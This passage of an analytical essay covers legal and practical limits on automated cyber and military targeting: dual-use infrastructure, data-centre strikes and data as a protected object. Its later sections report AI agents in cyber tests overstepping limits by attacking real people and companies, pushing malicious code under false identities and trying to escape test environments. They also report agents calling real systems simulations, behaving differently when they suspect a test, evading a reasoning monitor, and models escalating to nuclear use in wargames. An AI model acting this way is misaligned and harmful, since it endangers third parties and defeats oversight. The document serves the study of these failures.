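The simplest precaution is not to use code that spreads. A system can instead act on one machine through a connection that the system's owner can cut. If the code has to spread, its developers can make it erase itself after a set time and restrict where it runs, as Haataja recommends. Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012, but by then it had spread far beyond Natanz.

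Code confined to one machine can still have effects elsewhere. Snowden claimed that in 2012 the NSA tried to break into a major Syrian internet router and accidentally ruined it, which temporarily crippled internet access in the country. Zetter describes a better-documented mistake by Microsoft, which disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains while taking down two networks of hijacked computers. People planned that operation and had far more time than an automated system would have.

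A defender could avoid many of these problems by choosing the targets before an attack, as in Long's option of disabling a hacking unit's own servers. Analysts would also have to find out what else depends on those servers and test a way to disable them that does not spread to other systems. When the unit attacked, software could disable only those servers. This might cut hijacked computers off from the people giving them orders, but it would not stop every attack.

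Such a list would need constant updating. Suppose it contains 50 rented servers, and the unit replaces one in ten each week. After four weeks the unit still controls only about 33 of the original servers, and the hosting companies may have rented the other 17 to new customers. Checking the list every week would keep outdated entries to about five, but each check gives the unit another chance to notice that someone is watching.

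## Targets that serve soldiers and civilians at once

A rented server can pass from a hacking unit to an innocent customer within a week. Power grids, phone networks, satellites, cloud computing and banks are harder to classify because they serve soldiers and civilians at the same time. As Long acknowledged, some targets are partly counterforce and partly countervalue. He noted that some states may rely heavily on commercial electricity and civilian communications to run their air defences.

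| System | Military users | Civilian users | Why it is hard to hit only the military part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Radar sites, arms factories | Hospitals, waterworks, homes | They share power stations and lines |
| Telecommunications | Units sending orders and reports | Ambulance services, businesses | The same masts and cables carry both |
| Satellites | Ships, aircraft, missile crews | Airlines, phone companies, farmers | One satellite may serve all of them |
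| Cloud computing | Intelligence staff, military AI systems | Banks, shops, delivery firms | Their data may be in one building |
| Finance | Armies paying soldiers and suppliers | Anyone with wages or savings | The payments go through the same banks |

According to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026), the law of war classifies an object as either civilian or a military objective and does not recognise "dual-use" as a legal concept. An object can be a military objective even if civilians use it heavily, but the limits on civilian harm still apply.

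A rule that let an automated system attack anything soldiers use would make much of a modern economy a target. If the rule instead protected anything civilians use, an opponent could run its radars from the city grid without risk to their power supply. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature comes close to this second rule. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* argues that power stations, refineries and warehouses can never be military by nature, though a manual on air and missile warfare has been read as putting oil installations and main transport routes in that category.

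Whether a bank is a military objective also depends on whether objects that sustain an enemy's war effort count as military objectives. The United States says they do, and that they can include oil produced for export. Most states reject this view because nearly every business in a country at war helps pay for the war. A bank that handles oil revenue might therefore qualify on the American view but not on the majority view.

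### One power station, an air-defence network and a hospital

Suppose a 500-megawatt power station supplies a city, including its hospital, and an air-defence network that uses 2 megawatts. The station is a military objective only if, at the time of the attack, it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

The station probably passes the first part of the test, because it powers the radars. It makes no difference that civilians use more than 99 per cent of its output.

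The second part depends on facts that are much harder to establish. Suppose the attacker plans a single air raid in six hours, and the radars have generators with 48 hours of fuel. Destroying the power station would not weaken the radars during the raid, so it would offer little or no military advantage. If the generators were broken, the same strike could switch the radars off just as the aircraft arrived, even though the station would look the same from outside.

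If the station qualifies as a military objective, the attacker still has to weigh the harm to civilians, including foreseeable harm from the loss of hospital care, clean water and sewage treatment. If repairs take ten days and the hospital has one day of generator fuel, it will be without power for nine days unless someone brings more fuel. The attacker must also consider less harmful methods, such as cutting only the line to the radar site.

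| What the system needs to know | Why it matters | What it could sense |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the station is supplying the radars now | Contribution to military action | The power lines, but not how the operators have set the switches |
| Whether the radars have working generators | Military advantage | Heat from a running generator, but not its fuel level |
| When friendly aircraft will arrive | Military advantage | Nothing, so the owner has to supply the plan |
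| How long the hospital can manage alone | Civilian harm | Almost nothing from outside |
| Whether another way to cut the radars' power exists | Precautions | Nothing without a current map of the grid |

Software inside the grid operator's network could read the switch settings and the load on each line. But the software's owner would have to break into that network beforehand, and the software still could not measure how much fuel the hospital had.

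Under the prevailing view, an attacker must treat an object as civilian in case of doubt. An automated system that cannot establish whether a power station supplies military radars should therefore leave the station alone. Planners could assess the station in advance, but their assessment would lapse if the radars moved or switched to another supply.

Planners also have to assess each power station separately, because the law does not allow them to treat a country's whole energy sector as one target. In July 2026, President Trump threatened to bomb one Iranian bridge or power plant every time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. A programmer could easily automate this rule, which needs only a trigger and a list of targets. Just Security replied that the strikes would be unlawful unless each bridge or plant first qualified as a military objective.

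Governments often give a military reason for attacking a grid. After a strike on a 330-kilovolt power facility in Zaporizhzhia, Russia's defence ministry said the facility had supplied arms manufacturers, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. Such a reason does not settle whether the attack was lawful. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system, and it has held in other cases that an attack on civilians can be a war crime even if it also had a military target. The Lieber Institute says judges may infer an unlawful purpose from the circumstances. If an automated system struck power stations by category, judges would have a clear pattern to examine.

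### When a military target is the more dangerous choice

Some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton called this overlap entanglement in his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missile launches and also help defences intercept conventional missiles. Russia or China would have good reason to disable them in a conventional war, but American leaders might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

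Acton called this danger "misinterpreted warning" and described two other ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war. Leaders might fear that their nuclear forces would not survive, and fire them early. Or they might expect to lose the sensors they needed to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and strike the enemy's nuclear weapons while those sensors still worked. The usual stability objection to counterforce concerns attacks on nuclear weapons, but an attacker with no interest in those weapons could also create these dangers.

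Losing a satellite is more alarming if it would rarely happen in a conventional war. Suppose leaders put the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 1 per cent, and believe that an enemy planning one would blind their satellites first 90 per cent of the time. If an enemy fighting only a conventional war would do the same 30 per cent of the time, losing the satellites should raise the leaders' estimate to about 3 per cent. If such an enemy would do it only 3 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 23 per cent.

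No war between major nuclear powers has tested Acton's argument. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect a nuclear strike and would have been much more frightened by the same attack from the United States.

A counterforce limit, which restricts attacks to military targets, would still allow attacks on early-warning systems. Disabling a warning satellite would comply with the limit and kill nobody directly, but it might be much more likely to start a nuclear war than an hour's power cut in a city, which the limit would forbid. This comparison is uncertain, because Long warns that an attack on power supplies could affect military systems or make leaders suspect that someone had also penetrated their military networks.

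The owner could exclude shared systems by name, but governments keep many details of these systems secret. An automated system may not be able to detect that a communications relay carrying orders to a tank brigade also carries orders to missile crews.

### When an attack on banks kills fewer people

Long's cyber options include an attack on an opponent's banks and capital markets, which he thinks could cause very few civilian deaths. He expects an attack on the electricity supply to kill some people indirectly, for example when traffic signals fail. These examples suggest that attacking a civilian target can sometimes be morally preferable to attacking a military one. If software shuts down the network that controls a military base's electricity and the fault spreads to the nearby town, civilians may die, whereas a brief attack on banks may kill nobody.

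Attacks with a military aim can spread to civilian systems. Russia's 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network cut the remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept running, so the effect was mild, but a similar failure in a grid's control system could be much worse.

Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* (2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, although it lasted little more than a day. If an attack on a military network had a one-in-ten chance of causing a similar blackout, it would kill nine people on average. An attack on banks with a one-in-100 chance of causing a crisis would be equally deadly only if the crisis killed 900.

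A few hours without card payments are unlikely to cause such a crisis, but a long interruption could stop wages and food deliveries. When Ukrainian drones hit data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in October 2026, some customers temporarily could not check their balances, pay for purchases or transfer money, according to LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026). The article mentions no deaths from these outages. The outages are only a rough guide to the effects of a cyber attack on banks, because the damage was physical and affected many other services.

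Loss of trust is a more serious objection. If an attack only blocks access to accounts, the bank can show customers the same balances when service returns, but if it changes the balances, customers may not know which records to believe. Many may withdraw their money even after the bank has repaired the records. The surveys that Wilde cites measured trust in the state's protection, not what people would do if their savings appeared to vanish.

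The reversal is therefore persuasive for short interruptions that leave records intact. A designer can bar software from altering data, but cannot be sure how long an interruption will last. A civilian bank does not become a lawful target just because attacking it would kill fewer people, and a government may still see an attack on its financial system as a serious escalation.

### Data centres as targets

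Data centres combine several of these problems, because one building may hold a bank's accounts, a hospital's booking system and an army's intelligence files. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Accounts differ on whether the Bahrain site was a target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that a drone hit nearby, while Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, attribute the damage to debris from a downed drone.

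Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. But an attacker has to establish a target's role before striking it. Amazon is one of the Pentagon's cloud providers, but it is not publicly known whether any armed force used these buildings. According to Just Security, the United States probably did not keep its most sensitive data there, since US rules generally require cloud companies to store government data in the United States or on military premises. A data centre's security also hides which services it hosts, so even a careful attacker would struggle to foresee the civilian harm.

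The damage lasted much longer than the fires. Mint's *Decoded* reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered using backups or copies elsewhere. Backups also reduce the military value of such a strike, because an army with copies elsewhere may lose very little.

Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centres that autumn. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists Russian strikes on several Ukrainian sites from September to December, including one belonging to a bank. Russia's defence ministry said the sites handled intelligence or military communications, but its statements are weak evidence of how they were used.

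On 8 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, an attack Yandex confirmed. It injured nobody but halted the site completely, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Ukraine then hit two more Yandex sites and one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Yandex later said it could not restore 2.84 per cent of its cloud customers' data, Tom's Hardware reports in *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

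Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, which carries a Politico article, cites a senior official familiar with the operation who said Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could attack such targets. It also quotes Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, who thought the strikes probably violated the law of war. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law, said a data centre might qualify as a military objective if it was known to store military intelligence or run military AI. A wish to retaliate or the presence of propaganda accounts would not be enough.

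### Sabotage to deter rival AI projects

Other proposals would make data centres targets in peacetime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. As a last step it could bomb the data centre, although Hendrycks and his colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.

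Attacks on a rival's AI chips do not fit well into either category of nuclear targeting, counterforce or countervalue. Destroying the chips could deprive the rival of a future weapon, as counterforce does, but it could also wreck an important part of its civilian economy. These attacks would also come before any attack by the rival, so they are preventive strikes rather than responses.

To limit harm to civilians, Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI data centres built far from cities, much as the nuclear powers placed their missile silos. They also want inspections to help states avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. Remote sites would put fewer people near an attack, but they would not protect customers hundreds of kilometres away who depend on the servers.

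Inspections matter because sensors outside a building reveal little about the work inside. Clancy and Naugle estimate that a typical rack of servers draws 100 kilowatts or more when training AI models, and 15 to 30 when running finished ones. A site whose servers draw 100 megawatts could have 1,000 racks training a new model or 5,000 racks, at 20 kilowatts each, answering customers' questions, and it would give off about the same total heat either way. AI agents are also making everyday use more demanding, so the difference in power per rack may shrink. An automated system that attacked suspicious data centres would need access to the computers, or inspectors who had it, to tell training from everyday use.

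### Whether data is a protected object

The servers in a data centre are clearly objects under the law of war, but it is less clear whether the data on them is too. This matters most for cyber operations, which can wipe data without damaging equipment.

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, sort national positions into two broad groups. Under the restrictive reading, a cyber operation is an attack only if it causes physical harm, and data is generally not an object. Under the expansive reading, disabling a system can also be an attack, and the law protects essential civilian data. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and 32 of those covered the law of war. Some states still want further study.

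| Operation | Restrictive reading | Expansive reading |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb destroys servers holding civilian pension records | An attack; the damage to the servers matters, but generally not the lost data | An attack; the lost records may matter too |
| Software stops the servers for a week without damaging them | Not an attack unless physical harm follows | An attack |
| Software erases the records but leaves the servers working | Generally not an attack on an object | An attack on an object, if the records count as essential |

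Supporters of the restrictive reading of "object" argue that lawmakers wrote the rules for physical things and that many cyber operations cause only inconvenience. But permanently losing a country's pension records is very different from a one-day interruption. Russian hackers had used more than 15 kinds of data-wiping software against Ukraine by 2024, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024). The treaty that created the International Criminal Court does not define "object", so it does not settle whether erasing civilian data can be a war crime.

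Some lawyers have tried to protect only part of the data. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), a report on a workshop of legal and technical experts, describes two ways to divide it. One separates content, such as the text used to train an AI model, from the data that makes a system run, which includes the model itself. The other protects only essential data. The report criticises the second approach as impractical, partly because it is hard to tell when data stops being essential.

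That problem would be worse for an automated system. Software can recognise a file as a list of names and payments, but it may not be able to tell whether it is an old mailing record or the only record of who should receive a pension. An owner could avoid most of the dispute by forbidding the software to erase or alter any data that people have not already confirmed as military. The software could still block access to a server, although that might also be an attack under the expansive reading.

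## Whether AI agents keep to a limit on targets

A ban on erasing unconfirmed data protects a country's pension records only if the software follows it. Engineers can read the code that enforces a limit in conventional software. Nobody writes out an AI agent's decisions line by line, so its owner has to test how well it keeps to the limit.

### A separate check or a learned preference

Designers can limit an agent's targets in two main ways. They can add a separate check that examines each action the agent proposes and blocks any that breaks a rule, or they can train the agent until it tends to avoid forbidden targets by itself.

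The American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the best-known early example of a separate check, the "ethical governor", and described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. A robot's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor compares it with rules that programmers have taken from the law of war and the force's own orders. The governor permits the attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it. It then searches for a weapon and a firing position that would keep civilian harm acceptable, and blocks the attack if it finds none. In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on an enemy group gathered in a cemetery because its rules protected cemeteries.

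A fixed check works very well when the rule depends on something it can measure. If a network filter lets an agent connect to only 20 listed machines, the agent cannot attack any others, provided the filter has no flaws and every connection passes through it. The check is much weaker when the rule needs judgement, because it then relies on facts from another source. Arkin's governor could protect the cemetery because it was marked on the map, but the governor would not have detected an outdated label like the one on the school in Minab.

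A learned preference comes from training, in which developers reward some of a model's responses and not others. A trained agent might detect a playground in a picture of a supposed barracks, even though nobody wrote a rule about playgrounds. But training also rewards other things, such as finishing the task, and nobody can list in advance the cases in which these will override the preference.

| What the limit requires | Separate fixed check | Learned preference |
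|---|---|---|
| Attack only 20 listed machines | Can enforce this almost completely | Makes it likely |
| Spare every hospital | Protects the hospitals on its map | May spare an unmapped hospital, or hit a mapped one |
| Spare a power station unless it supplies radars now | Needs someone else to supply the answer | Can weigh the evidence, and can get it wrong |

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

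In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not the Keith Payne who argued with Acton about counterforce) had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken them. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions, which most nuclear powers have pledged to leave to people, but he thinks models may come to help select targets.

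Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 options, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

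Payne also built in accidents. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into one up to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the remaining game GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the options above that level are threats. The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of its 14 games.

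| Model | Limited nuclear strike or above | Threat of all-out nuclear attack or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident |

GPT-5.2 chose only military targets for its nuclear strikes, even when it escalated sharply. In a game about the survival of its government, with one turn left before the deadline, it chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An accident then moved its choice three steps up the menu of actions, to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. In another game it chose a final warning, and an accident turned that into the same all-out attack.

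Payne concludes that training shaped where GPT-5.2 aimed and where it stopped. However, a preference affects only the model's choices, and 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident. A separate check on outgoing orders could have stopped the attack on the cities if the fault occurred before the order reached the check, but not if it occurred later, in the missile itself.

Gemini showed no comparable restraint. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it threatened "a full strategic nuclear launch against Alpha's population centers". In another game it chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, after a warning in the scenario that an enemy attack was imminent. Claude never chose all-out war, although it often threatened to.

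These choices are hard to interpret because the menu ties the target to the severity of the attack. The limited nuclear strike hits a military target, the next option up hits a military base in the opponent's homeland, and only the highest option destroys cities. A model could not choose a huge attack on military targets alone or a small attack on one city, so stopping below the highest option could reflect an effort to spare civilians or only a limit on severity. GPT-5.2's written explanations are better evidence of a preference about targets, because the menu did not require it to mention avoiding population centres.

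GPT-5.2 showed restraint in its strikes but not in all its threats. Near the end of a game it had been losing to Claude, it chose an option described in the menu as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 never explicitly threatened civilians, which may be true of its own statements but does not fit the option it picked. Hitting military targets while threatening cities is close to what McNamara proposed in 1962.

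### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six of them. Before one nuclear strike on a final turn, it wrote that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed between the two kinds of game.

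The deadlines may not explain all of this. Payne built them into particular scenarios and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Some of those scenarios also strongly encouraged nuclear use. According to one, success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent could attack, and another included the line "all options must be considered".

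The result still matters for automated response systems because they nearly always work against a deadline. An owner who tested an agent only in slow, open-ended exercises could badly misjudge how it would behave with a missile 50 seconds away. Under time pressure, GPT-5.2 lost its reluctance to use nuclear weapons but mostly kept its preference for military targets. This is some evidence that training can produce a targeting constraint even where it fails to prevent escalation.

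The games are far too few to guarantee that a model will keep to a limit. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose to destroy cities in its eight games with a deadline. But if each game is an independent trial, a model that did so in 31 per cent of such games would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in eight. As with automated attribution, it would take hundreds of trials without a failure to show that the true rate was below 1 per cent.

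The cause of the preference is also uncertain. Payne suspects that it comes from training that rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer, but he accepts that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a later round of training could unintentionally weaken the preference, and the owner of an automated system would have to test the new version from the beginning.

### The same question, asked five times

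A model that keeps to a limit once should keep to it again when the same situation recurs. Jensen and colleagues tested this consistency in their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of August 2026. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

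A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On about a third of the questions, no answer came up more than three times. The researchers shuffled the options each time, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so some of the disagreement may come from the shuffling. That would still be a problem in a weapon, because the order of a list should not affect what the weapon attacks.

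The models also differed. ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its escalation answers, and GLM in 23 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose those options most often when advising North Korea. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided escalation altogether more often than any other model, at 58 per cent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, so a model's usual caution is a poor guide to its rarest and worst choices.

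None of this measures whether models prefer some targets to others. The five answers to an escalation question are to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. A model that would destroy an isolated airfield and one that would destroy a capital would give the same answer. The benchmark also tested GPT-5.2, so replacing "use of nuclear force" with separate options for striking a military base and a city would be a simple way to check Payne's finding on a much larger scale.

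### Agents that left the exercise

Recent cyber tests offer more direct evidence, because the agents chose real targets. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

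Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions. It went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

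AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

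In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in its own cyber tests. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. As in AISI's tests, the usual cyber safeguards were off.

| Test | What the instructions said about scope | Limit broken | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | A challenge on a simulated network, with no explicit ban on outside targets | Acted against real people and organisations | 9 of 43 runs |
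| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | The same | 1 of 35 runs |
| Anthropic, four Claude models | No internet access, but no list of permitted systems | Broke into real outside systems | 7 runs |

Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of cyber tests, and the fourth in a set of records that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

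The failures had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name nearly matched that of the fictional company in the exercise. This was a failure of target recognition, since a name is a very poor target profile. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to quit. A fault in the test software kept the run going, and the agent later broke into someone else's system.

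An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. It then broke into a neighbouring system, which it wrongly treated as part of the exercise, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Stopping may have been luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of Anthropic's replays from that moment.

Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Its written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the systems as real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

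OpenAI's models have also attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* lists OpenAI's account of the attack, and Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* links this attack to a test as well. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight released Claude models it tried attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs.

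### Telling a model that the target is real

In October, AISI (2026) investigated whether these agents would have kept to the limit if they had known that their targets were real, as part of a follow-up on why the models had failed to act as intended. Its researchers recreated the July test in simulation and gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, then edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

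The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Better target recognition would not have prevented these attacks, because the model could already answer correctly about its target.

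Anthropic's experiments on its own incident partly support the same conclusion. In replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real just as Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of them. When researchers stated bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

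The position of the warning may explain why AISI's edit failed and Anthropic's statement worked. AISI placed its information in a summary of earlier work, while Anthropic placed its statement just before the next action. Anthropic also tested a reminder that only systems named in the task were permitted. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last item in its context, 55 per cent one turn later and 40 per cent three turns later.

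These incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and some involved more than a thousand actions. An owner should not rely on a target limit stated only once, at the start of such a task. Repeating the limit before every action would probably help a great deal, but even a fresh reminder failed one time in ten.

The wording of a limit also matters, and a clear ban restrained Opus 4.7 far more than a better description of its target did. The model had described its target as a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed it had permission. In replays, it engaged the company's system 69 per cent of the time, and a business record showing that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. A firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

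### How well a separate check would have worked

Anthropic also replayed its incidents through auto mode, a safeguard from its coding product. Much like Arkin's governor, auto mode reviews each action before it runs and can block it, but it applies its rules with an AI classifier. It would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. The research model's work looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block. A check that must decide whether an attack is part of the permitted task faces the same difficulty as the agent.

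The difference between 66 and 7 per cent grows over a whole attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the agent can try each one three times before the check calls a person. If each attempt independently has a 66 per cent chance of being blocked, the agent completes all five steps about 18 per cent of the time. If the chance is 7 per cent, it completes them more than 99 per cent of the time. Mythos 5 would probably succeed less than 18 per cent of the time. In a small number of trials, it often responded to a block by trying something similar, which auto mode blocked again.

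A check can also fail by trusting the agent's own account. Anthropic tried a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning after the event. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning described everything as a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning is not always better, since the same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model had admitted the harm in its reasoning. A sensible design would use an agent's reasoning only as evidence against its actions and ignore any excuses.

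Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test network had been cut off from the internet as intended. But an automated system that counter-attacks has to reach outside machines, as would any agent working under the August 2026 memorandum on foreign criminal groups. An owner can set a firm limit by blocking every address except those on an approved list, although the agent then cannot act against an unlisted server.

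### Newer models, and models that suspect a test

Later models have kept to limits better than Mythos 5, but not well enough to rely on. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In a new simulated exercise, Anthropic stated the permitted scope but made the task impossible within it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

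Those figures do not show steady progress, since the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in only 21 and 22 per cent of runs. The trend was clearer in a separate test of whether agents would try to escape a closed test environment. Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. An agent can therefore improve on one limit but not another, so an owner would have to test the exact limit that matters.

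Anthropic thinks its training choices contributed to the problem. It had developed exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure when a task could not be done within the rules. It left these exercises out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now thinks that was a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises made fewer biased excuses for breaking rules.

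In the simulated exercise, every model that did serious harm had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but called the people bots or actors. It was right that the exercise was simulated, but it had also described the real internet as fake. Its willingness to attack targets it believes are fake could therefore endanger real ones, whereas a model that attacked only simulated people might be harmless in real use.

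A model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models attacked less because of better training or because they noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If a model held back only when it suspected a test, and it suspected one in 90 per cent of test runs but only 10 per cent of real ones, tests would greatly overstate how well it behaves in real use.

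| How often the model breaks the limit | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% when it suspects a test, 20% when it does not | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| 20% when it suspects a test, 1% when it does not | 18.1% | 2.9% |

An owner who saw only the test results would choose the wrong model. Reading the models' reasoning might help the owner tell the models apart, but only if the reasoning included their suspicions.

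More realistic tests would reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use, although it still lists models' awareness of tests as a limitation. The researchers were able to compare their scenarios with data from real use. Nobody has such data for a nuclear attack, and there is little for a large cyber war.

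An automated military response system might also spend years in exercises before facing a real attack, which it could then easily classify as another exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. Under that recommendation, a weapon's owner would count a strike on a simulated hospital as a failure to keep to the limit, regardless of any explanation in the software's output.

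## Whether an opponent can believe in the limit, or exploit it

The owner of an automated system can test it repeatedly, but an opponent has to judge it from outside. This matters because one side often restrains its targeting in exchange for similar restraint from the other. McNamara's plan to spare Soviet cities, for example, could work only if Soviet leaders noticed it. A secret limit may still save civilians, but it gives the other side no reason to adopt a similar limit.

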